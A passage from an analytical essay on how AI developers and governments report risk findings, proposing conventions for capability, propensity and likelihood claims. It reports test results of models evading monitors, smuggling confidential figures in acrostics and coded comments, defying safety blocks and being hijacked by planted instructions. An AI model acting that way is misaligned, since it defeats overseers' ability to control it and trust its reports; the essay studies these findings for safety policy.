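The opening summary is less helpful. It states that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, and that K3 performs "significantly below" them. It omits K3's one complete success, which matters more than the average to someone defending a small network.

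CAISI had assessed GLM-5.2 alone earlier that month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. "Probably" here expresses doubt about whether other tests would produce the same ranking, so it is closer to a statement of confidence than to a prediction.

CAISI's hedges also vary within the document. In the summary, CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested against agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an e-mail or document for an agent to obey. In the chapter on agent security, CAISI calls it "probably more robust" than "other open weight models". The second wording seems to express a higher probability, and it extends the comparison to models from every country, but both statements rest on the same tests.

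The results chapters cover capabilities, agent security and safeguards, but none is devoted to propensities. The safeguards chapter does measure one propensity, the model's tendency to refuse requests it could fulfil. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that required building working exploits. CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. A high refusal rate would therefore offer little protection against a skilled attacker, who could remove the refusals and keep the capability.

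As in the news coverage of Astra, someone describing another group's measurement can present it as a verdict on risk. In 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Poor security could support that conclusion, but lower performance and higher cost are reasons to consider a product poor value.

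The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. It had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the framework separates capability from risk.

### Scientists who disagree

The International AI Safety Report has to represent experts with very different views. Song and colleagues quote a passage from its first full edition, published in 2025, about loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. According to the passage, there is broad consensus that current AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk", but expert opinion varies greatly on how likely it is "within the next several years". Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a "modest-likelihood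 risk" that deserves attention because of its severity.

The passage separates capability from likelihood well. It also reports a spread of opinion where an intelligence agency would usually have to give one judgement, which is more honest than an average that few of the experts would accept. But it gives no probabilities for the three views. Two experts who choose "implausible" and "modest-likelihood" might both have 3 per cent in mind, and Sherman Kent's colleagues showed how easily people can use the same phrase for different probabilities. The passage also doesn't explain whether the experts disagree about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave or how well people will contain it.

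The 2026 edition gives more attention to the limits of testing. It reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which weakens evidence about both capability and propensity. It also describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An October 2025 update had already covered such precautions. These passages explain why the companies acted, but they do not establish that the models would have helped a novice succeed.

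### What tests can exclude

Song and colleagues wrote in the 2025 Singapore Consensus that testing could not yet "rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The 2026 edition repeats the sentence but also warns that "high" levels of biological-weapon risk are "no longer ruled out", which implies that tests once ruled them out.

Both statements can be true. If a model fails at easy preliminary steps despite strong elicitation, testers have good reason to think it cannot complete the whole task, and older models often failed in this way. Excluding *every* harmful capability or behaviour is much harder, because a dangerous response may appear only after an unusual prompt. The 2025 edition mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. The 2026 edition would be clearer if it explained which kind of exclusion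 it means. It also applies "high" to risk, although in OpenAI's framework High is a level of capability.

The two editions also differ on propensity. The 2025 edition describes assessing a system's propensities as "necessary" for judging how likely its capabilities are to cause harm, while the 2026 edition describes it as "also useful". The newer wording makes it easier to infer the likelihood of harm from capability alone. That may be acceptable for misuse, where people supply the intent, but not for harm that a model causes without being asked to.

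The 2026 edition also drops the phrase "against the preferences of their developers" from the 2025 definition of propensity, leaving only how often and why systems use control-undermining capabilities. Under the shorter definition, a model that evades a monitor because its developer told it to would count as showing a propensity, a case the older definition excluded.

### The law in Europe and California

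The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly distinguishes capability from propensity. Its list of sources of systemic risk has one group for model capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and another for model propensities. The second group includes a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, resistance to changes in goals, and collusion with other AI systems. It also includes unreliable performance, which may reflect a lack of skill, so the separation is imperfect.

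Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must describe a model's capabilities and propensities in the Model Report they send to the EU's AI Office. They must also document their evaluations and estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. Estimating likelihood is therefore a separate step under the Code, but including propensities in the risk tiers is optional.

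California's SB 53, which has no equivalent pair of categories, requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model has *capabilities* that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk partly by its size: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It describes the required likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", without giving a percentage.

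California's statute in effect separates capability from propensity in its rules on incidents, though it does not use the word "propensity". Developers must report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Under this rule, OpenAI would not have to report its finding that Astra could evade monitors when staff told it to, but it might have to report the same conduct in ordinary work.

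### Could one vocabulary serve both?

A minister may read NCSC's forecast and AISI's test results in the same week, which is a good reason to use the same terms in both. Intelligence analysts and testers could at least agree on what "capability", "propensity" and "likelihood" mean, since the definitions don't depend on whether the evidence comes from an informant or a test.

Government testers already cooperate on methods. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced that a network of bodies from nine countries and the European Union has published a list of key practices and open questions. NIST is also inviting comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But testers who agree on how to run a test may still describe its results differently.

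The probability words are harder to apply. Kimi K3's success in 1 of 10 attempts at taking over a small company network would be "highly unlikely" on the yardstick. That sounds reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Calling a model that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts "likely" to take over a network would overstate the risk, because it sounds like a prediction that an attack will happen.

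The yardstick is better reserved for real-world events, such as a successful attack on a British hospital by the end of 2027. NCSC could use AISI's success rates to estimate the probability of such an attack, but it would also have to judge how many attackers would choose a hospital and how well hospitals defend themselves, so its estimate would be a judgement even if the success rates were exact.

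## Clearer conventions for reporting findings

Published risk findings mislead more often by leaving out details than by stating something false. AISI's advice to organisations left out how small its test network was, OpenAI's August post gave no scores, and Anthropic gives no range for "very low". Writers would leave out less if a convention listed the details each kind of claim needs, and researchers have already worked out parts of one.

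### What earlier proposals cover

The easiest step would be for AI researchers to use the climate panel's defined terms, which have survived three decades of public controversy, and print the range beside each term, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)". But this would help only with likelihood. The terms are also too coarse for rare catastrophes, as the intelligence scales are, because the lowest one, "exceptionally unlikely", covers the whole range from 0 to 1 per cent.

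*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much fuller standard, but only for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Its 28 criteria cover the danger a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, how people did on the same questions, and the conclusions. Reviewers award a point, half a point or nothing for each. Some criteria concern the developer's judgement. For example, a developer should state which result would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether any of them disagreed.

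STREAM grades how well a test is reported rather than the quality of the test. A developer could get full marks for fully describing a poor test, and readers could then see that it was poor. *Comparing recent releases to the STREAM framework* (Reed, 2025) applies the standard to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Canadian government guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), also asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and the contexts its results should inform. Readers who know that a test was meant to find the limit of a model's ability are less likely to mistake the score for a measure of how the model usually behaves.

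Neither standard deals with the step from test results to the likelihood of harm, which is the focus of *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). The paper adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants, where they map the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways that nobody mapped. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as powers of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

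In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine how much confidence to place in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They compare its reader to someone hearing a weather forecast, who needs to know both what the forecaster predicts and how often such predictions come true. They tried to quantify their confidence in a fragment of an argument that a model could not add much to the danger of cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With only 95 per cent confidence in each part, and assuming the parts were independent, their confidence in the whole would have been about 70 per cent. They doubt that anyone can reach 99.3 per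 cent for judgements about the future, but found that trying to quantify confidence can improve the argument.

Barrett and colleagues treat confidence as a probability, whereas intelligence analysts use the word to describe the quality of the evidence. The analysts' meaning suits risk reports better, because readers can easily misread a sentence that gives one percentage for the likelihood of harm and another for confidence in the argument.

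### The details each claim needs

The convention below combines parts of these proposals with rules from intelligence work. "New" marks a rule that comes from none of them.

| Kind of claim | What the writer states | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Task, conditions, elicitation, safeguards in force, successes out of attempts, and whether the result is a lower bound | STREAM, except for the lower-bound label |
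| Propensity | Behaviour, situation, pressure applied, events out of opportunities with an interval, signs of evaluation awareness, and likeness to real use | STREAM for the interval; the rest is new |
| Intent | The purpose claimed and the evidence for it | New |
| "Cannot rule out" | Whether evidence, a lack of evidence or a precautionary rule is the reason | New, with pass marks set in advance from STREAM |
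| Likelihood | Event, period and exposure, with a number or range beside any probability word | Experiments on readers for the number; exposure is new |
| Confidence | A separate sentence that gives the reason | Directive 203 and British practice |
| Rare disasters | A range in powers of ten, and how the writer arrived at it | Probabilistic risk assessment; the second part is new |
| Overall rating | The inputs, the kind of claim each one is, and the reason for any change | Directive 203 for changes; the rest is new |

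The details in every row should also appear in the same sentence as the claim or in the next few sentences. STREAM requires only that they appear in the same document. But in an experiment that gave readers a link to a table of definitions, fewer than half opened it, so conditions stated forty pages from a claim probably won't reach many readers.

The obvious objection is that system cards are already too long. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's cards grew from one page for GPT-3 to about 60 for GPT-5, though the one for GPT-5.2 had only 27. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200 pages. Khuu and colleagues counted 74 claims in the GPT-5 card. Adding 60 words to each would lengthen the card by about 4,400 words, or perhaps nine pages.

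Developers can avoid most of that by applying the rules only to claims in the opening summary and claims that a release decision depends on. Vague writing also takes up readers' time. Khuu and colleagues needed about ten hours of meetings to agree on what the 74 claims were. They then traced the claims to 22 requirements that the card leaves implicit, including one that says only that the model should be fair. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that many criteria take only a few sentences to answer.

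### Writing up a capability test

A capability finding can follow this pattern: "The model succeeded in *x* of *y* attempts when directed to do *task* under *conditions*, with *tools and budget* and with *safeguards* on or off. This is a lower bound on its ability."

How a report accounts for safeguards can determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra scored 63 per cent, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. But it had refused to answer many questions fully, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. Readers need both figures because the lower one understates what Astra knows and the higher one is a deliberate upper bound.

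Writers should also state whether the successes were genuine. OpenAI discloses in the system card that, in one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one to run its own code.

OpenAI's main finding about cyber capability is a good candidate for rewriting. The card states that "Astra reaches the Critical level in Cybersecurity capability". With the details that OpenAI published two days earlier, the claim might read:

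> A version of Astra with special access for security work, when directed to attack, found previously unknown flaws in one hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of one hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. It succeeded in *x* of *y* attempts, with a budget of *z* per attempt. Human experts led the tests and helped the model *n* times. These results are a lower bound. We infer from them and our benchmarks that Astra could do the same to many critical systems without human help, which would meet our Critical threshold.

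OpenAI would have to fill in the letters. The rewrite is many times longer than the original, but it separates what OpenAI observed from what it inferred.

Some of this information could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit hazardous details if the developer has shown them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public gets the main findings, the results on public benchmarks and the limitations. Trusted networks also get full threat models and in-depth methods. Specific weaknesses of a model and private datasets are withheld from both groups. The tier for some items may depend on the result, presumably because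 describing a test is safer when the model failed it.

Most of the information covered by the convention belongs in the public tier. An attacker learns little from the number of attempts or from whether the safeguards were on. Cost is a harder case, since a criminal who reads that a network attack costs $168 may be more inclined to try one. But defenders need the same figure to judge how many attackers to expect, so the default should be to publish it.

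### Writing up a propensity test

Propensity findings follow this pattern: "In *situation*, under *pressure*, the model did *behaviour* in *x* of *y* runs (95 per cent interval *a* to *b*). Its output described the situation as a possible test in *c* of those runs. The situation differs from ordinary use in *these ways*."

OpenAI comes close to this in its account of a test with a simulated message board. During a browsing task, the model could find posts urging it to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of samples and never followed the improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in 84 per cent and followed them in 52 per cent. OpenAI adds that it "deliberately designed and repeatedly revised" the test to bring out this behaviour, so readers should not treat 52 per cent as Sol's rate in ordinary work. The same passage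 should include the number of runs and the share in which each model suspected a test.

The card is less complete on how Astra reacts when a second model blocks one of its commands as unsafe. It states that "GPT 6 Astra made no attempts to bypass the monitor". A reader could take this as a general fact about Astra's character. Here is a version that follows the pattern:

> We gave Astra office tasks in which a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. Astra could stop, look for a safer way or defy the block. It defied the block in 0 of *n* runs, so its true rate in this situation could be as high as about 3/*n*. GPT-5.6 Sol defied the block in 5 per cent of runs at the highest reasoning setting. We applied *this much* pressure to finish the task. Astra said it suspected a test in *c* per cent of runs. The test covers only this kind of restriction, and we ran it without our system-level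 safeguards.

Near this result, the card reports that Sol went beyond retrying the command and exploited gaps in the blocking system in 0.3 per cent of cases. A rate that rounds to 0.3 per cent requires at least 286 runs, which gives a minimum for *n*. If Astra did at least as many runs as Sol, the upper bound on its rate is about 1 per cent or lower, a good result that OpenAI could have stated without harming its case.

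### Intent, and what "cannot rule out" should add

A writer who attributes a purpose to a model should give the evidence for it and say how strong that evidence is. Often the writer can leave the purpose out.

OpenAI describes a test in which both Astra and Sol smuggled out confidential company figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments on a web page, where monitors caught them more easily. OpenAI writes that Astra "did not have lower obfuscation intent". This usefully stops readers from crediting Astra with more honesty than Sol, but tests of this type set the model a secret side task, so the testers supplied the aim. OpenAI could have made the same point, and claimed only what it observed, by writing "Both models hid the figures, and Astra hid them less skilfully".

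"We cannot rule out" needs a reason after it. The convention offers one for each of the phrase's three readings, and a writer may need to combine them:

- "because our tests found *these signs* of the ability";
- "because our tests were too *easy, few or short* to exclude it";
- "because our rules treat a model as having the ability until tests exclude it".

OpenAI's passage on Astra's biological capability shows that it is practical to state the evidence for a judgement, how weak that evidence might be and what would overturn the judgement. The company treats Astra as High in this area as a precaution. It explains that Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, that two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with people could change the conclusion.

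STREAM also suggests fixing a pass mark before the test. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60 per cent. A model that scores below 60 almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60 is only minor evidence that the model has the skill. With this pass mark, "we cannot rule out expert skill" would mean specifically that the model scored above 60 on a test too easy to prove the skill.

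### Likelihood without false precision

After describing its replay of staff coding tasks, OpenAI writes: "Overall the prevalence of this behavior is very low." The company had a better answer available, since it had just measured the rate. A rewrite can drop the probability words altogether:

> In replays of 54,218 coding tasks from our own staff, our monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or 0.063 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.043 to 0.088). If new tasks are similar, we expect between 4 and 9 flags in every 10,000. Our staff give Astra *n* such tasks a month. We make no estimate for customers, whose tasks and permissions differ. We are uncertain mainly because the monitor relies on Astra's written reasoning, which reveals less than Sol's did.

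"Flags" is deliberate, because the monitor may miss some misbehaviour and wrongly flag some harmless acts.

Few people would object to numbers here, because OpenAI was reporting a count. The objection to false precision is stronger when a number expresses a judgement, such as the chance that criminals will use a model to shut down a hospital within a year. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this objection in 2018 with nearly 900,000 forecasts about world politics. Rounding the forecasts to the coarse bands that common probability words imply, including the bands American intelligence analysts use, made them less accurate because it removed real information contained in the forecasters' finer distinctions.

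This is good evidence for giving percentages on questions such as whether a government will fall by December, but much weaker evidence for giving them on catastrophes. Forecasting tournaments commonly score people by the squared error of their probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an event at one in a thousand when it is really one in a million loses, on average, about a millionth of a point on a scale from 0 to 1, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of a thousand on every rare disaster and still win the tournament.

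The width of the range should therefore match what the writer knows. A tester with 54,218 replays can give two significant figures, while an analyst judging criminals' plans might write "between 2 and 20 per cent". If a writer cannot defend any range, writing "we have no estimate, because [reason]" is more honest than writing "low".

The reason for a confidence judgement matters more than its level, so the convention requires the reason and leaves "high", "moderate" or "low" optional. Anthropic gave a good example in August when it wrote about its internal model's ability to automate research. As Axios quoted it, the company was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A reader can infer from this reason that the remedy is harder tests.

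### A scale in powers of ten

For rare and severe events, the convention uses odds instead of words. The right-hand column shows how many independent trials, all without an event, would support the upper end of each range, according to the rule of three.

| Chance per occasion | Event-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | – |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
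| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The rows have no names or codes, because readers would have to look them up. A figure on a boundary goes in the higher row. A writer who is very unsure can give a range that covers several rows, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100". That looks clumsy, but a minister can learn far more from it than from "remote" about how little anyone knows.

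Unlike words, the ranges can be combined by simple arithmetic. If a harm needs two steps, each with a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of both is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, provided that the second estimate assumes the first step has happened. The result spans two rows because the uncertainty has grown. If there are eight separate routes to a harm, each with a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the total chance is between about 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 125.

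The table gives chances per occasion, but decision-makers usually want the chance per year. For example, if staff give a model a million tasks a year and the developer wants to claim a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 1,000, the chance per task must be below 1 in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion realistic trials. No developer will run that many, so any such claim must rest on an argument about what the model can do or what the safeguards would stop.

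Every figure on the scale should therefore come with one of three labels. "Measured" means the trials in the table were run, "extrapolated" means the writer extended a trend from more common events, and "judged" means the figure is expert opinion. Without the label, a reader might give a committee's guess of 1 in 100,000 the same weight as 30,000 clean tests.

Severity needs a definition too. Wisakanto and colleagues divide it into bands like those for likelihood. A writer can also use a legal definition, such as the one for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

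### Overall ratings and their inputs

Reports should list the evidence behind an overall rating, because readers often overestimate it. METR found that Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's own staff, since the model had become too good for most of the relevant tests. Writing the rating as "very low (based mainly on a survey of 16 staff)" would help readers decide how much weight to give it.

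The best-known sentence of this kind comes from Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6: "We argue that the overall risk is very low but not negligible." The 2025 pilot report was clearer in one respect. There, Anthropic (2025) named the event in the same sentence as the rating, as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The rewrite below restores the event and adds the inputs:

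> We judge that there is between a 1 in *x* and a 1 in *y* chance that, within *period*, Claude Opus 4.6 will act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes harm in which people's bad intentions play a central part. Our judgement rests on two claims about propensity: our usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, and we found no such goals when we tested this one. It also rests on two claims about capability: the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, and it would have great difficulty causing ambitious harm under our safeguards. If it can hide its goals, our test results are only weak evidence about whether it has them. The rating is the same as for Claude Opus 4, a less capable model, because *reason*.

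Only Anthropic can supply the period, the odds and the reason. The company has doubts about giving a precise probability, but even a very wide range would exclude some readings of "very low".

When a rating changes, the writer should state whether the model, the evidence, the safeguards or the definitions changed. Anthropic did this in part in August, when it cited increased uncertainty as the reason for the move to "low". But thezvi notes that Anthropic had also reworded its risk thresholds, and that the threshold for novel biological weapons now covers only a model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Someone comparing ratings under the old and new definitions could think a model is safer when the definition is just narrower.

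Stelling, Murray and colleagues found the same problem in the companies' safety policies (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Some commitments seem to have weakened over time, and without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a lower standard.

A change log is most useful if it also records which conclusions depend on each corrected claim. Three days after publishing its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The correction matters because the case for low risk relies partly on monitoring. The log entry would be better with one more sentence on whether the narrower test affected the risk rating.

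Lawyers may resist these conventions, because nobody can prove a vague rating wrong. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they studied below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they will tolerate, and found that the policies often rely on undefined words such as "severe" and "acceptable". They also note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy, and that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

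The legal worry is weak for test results. "Astra defied the block in 0 of *n* runs" describes past runs without implying a promise about future ones, so it is easier to defend in court than "Astra respects restrictions". California's statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts a developer's statements if they were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. A developer can better show good faith by stating a range and the reasons for it than by using an adjective.

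The worry is more serious for forecasts of disaster. A jury may be harsher on a company that estimated a one in a thousand chance of mass death and went ahead than on one that never made an estimate. If companies respond by making no estimates, everyone is worse off. Legislators could protect estimates that developers document in good faith, or let developers file the figure with a regulator and publish only the inputs. European rules already treat much of the documentation this way.

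### A trial that could prove the convention wrong

The convention is based on the assumption that added details will improve readers' understanding, but nobody has tested this with system cards. A first test could compare how well readers understand AISI's short sentence about Claude Mythos Preview and a fuller version, but it would not show which details help.

A better trial would use four versions of a mock system card, each two or three pages long with about eight findings. The first would use developers' current wording, the second would add conditions such as "directed to attack" and "no active defenders", the third would add counts and ranges instead, and the fourth would add both. The researchers would randomly assign each reader to one version. They should recruit civil servants, journalists and company security staff as well as members of the public.

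After reading, each person would answer three questions about a capability finding. How often does the model succeed when told to attack? How often would it attack without being told to? How likely is a real attack on a company like yours within a year? Each question would include the option "not stated". If the finding is that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts when instructed to attack, the right answer to the first question is about 30 per cent under the test conditions, and the right answer to the other two is "not stated".

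The main measure would be the share of readers who recognise that the finding says nothing about unprompted attacks. Suppose 40 per cent do so with current wording, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50 per cent. The usual formula, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the 5 per cent significance level, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

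readers on each side of a comparison. Half of all readers see the conditions and half do not, and the same is true of the counts, so 770 readers can test both additions, as long as neither greatly changes the effect of the other.

The researchers should publish in advance which results would count against the convention, such as a negligible gain. With 385 readers in each group, the 95 per cent interval extends about 7 points either way, so an observed gain of 2 points would make a true gain of 10 unlikely, and the convention's extra words would be hard to justify.

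The counts could also mislead readers, who might remember "3 in 10" and repeat it as the chance of an attack. If readers who saw the counts judged a real attack more likely than those who did not, developers should keep the conditions in the text and move the counts to a table. Asking the same questions a week later would show whether any benefit lasts once readers no longer have the text in front of them.

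The sentence about confidence needs a separate check. Half the readers would see a 10 per cent failure rate based on ten runs, and the other half the same rate based on 1,000 runs, each with a sentence on the strength of the evidence. The first group should be less sure of the figure. If both groups are equally sure, the sentence has failed, and the convention may even make weak findings look rigorous. The researchers could also have language models summarise all four versions and give the summaries to further readers, since people who read only a summary won't see the conditions it leaves out.

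Writers may apply a reporting convention inconsistently, just as readers may misunderstand it. McCaslin and colleagues had five people use a near-final draft of STREAM to score the same two reports, and clarified the wording in response to their feedback. In a similar check here, several safety staff could each write up the finding from the same test log and then compare their versions. If one writes "cannot rule out, because our tests found signs of the ability" and another writes "cannot rule out, because our tests were too easy", the convention needs rewriting before anyone tests it with the public.
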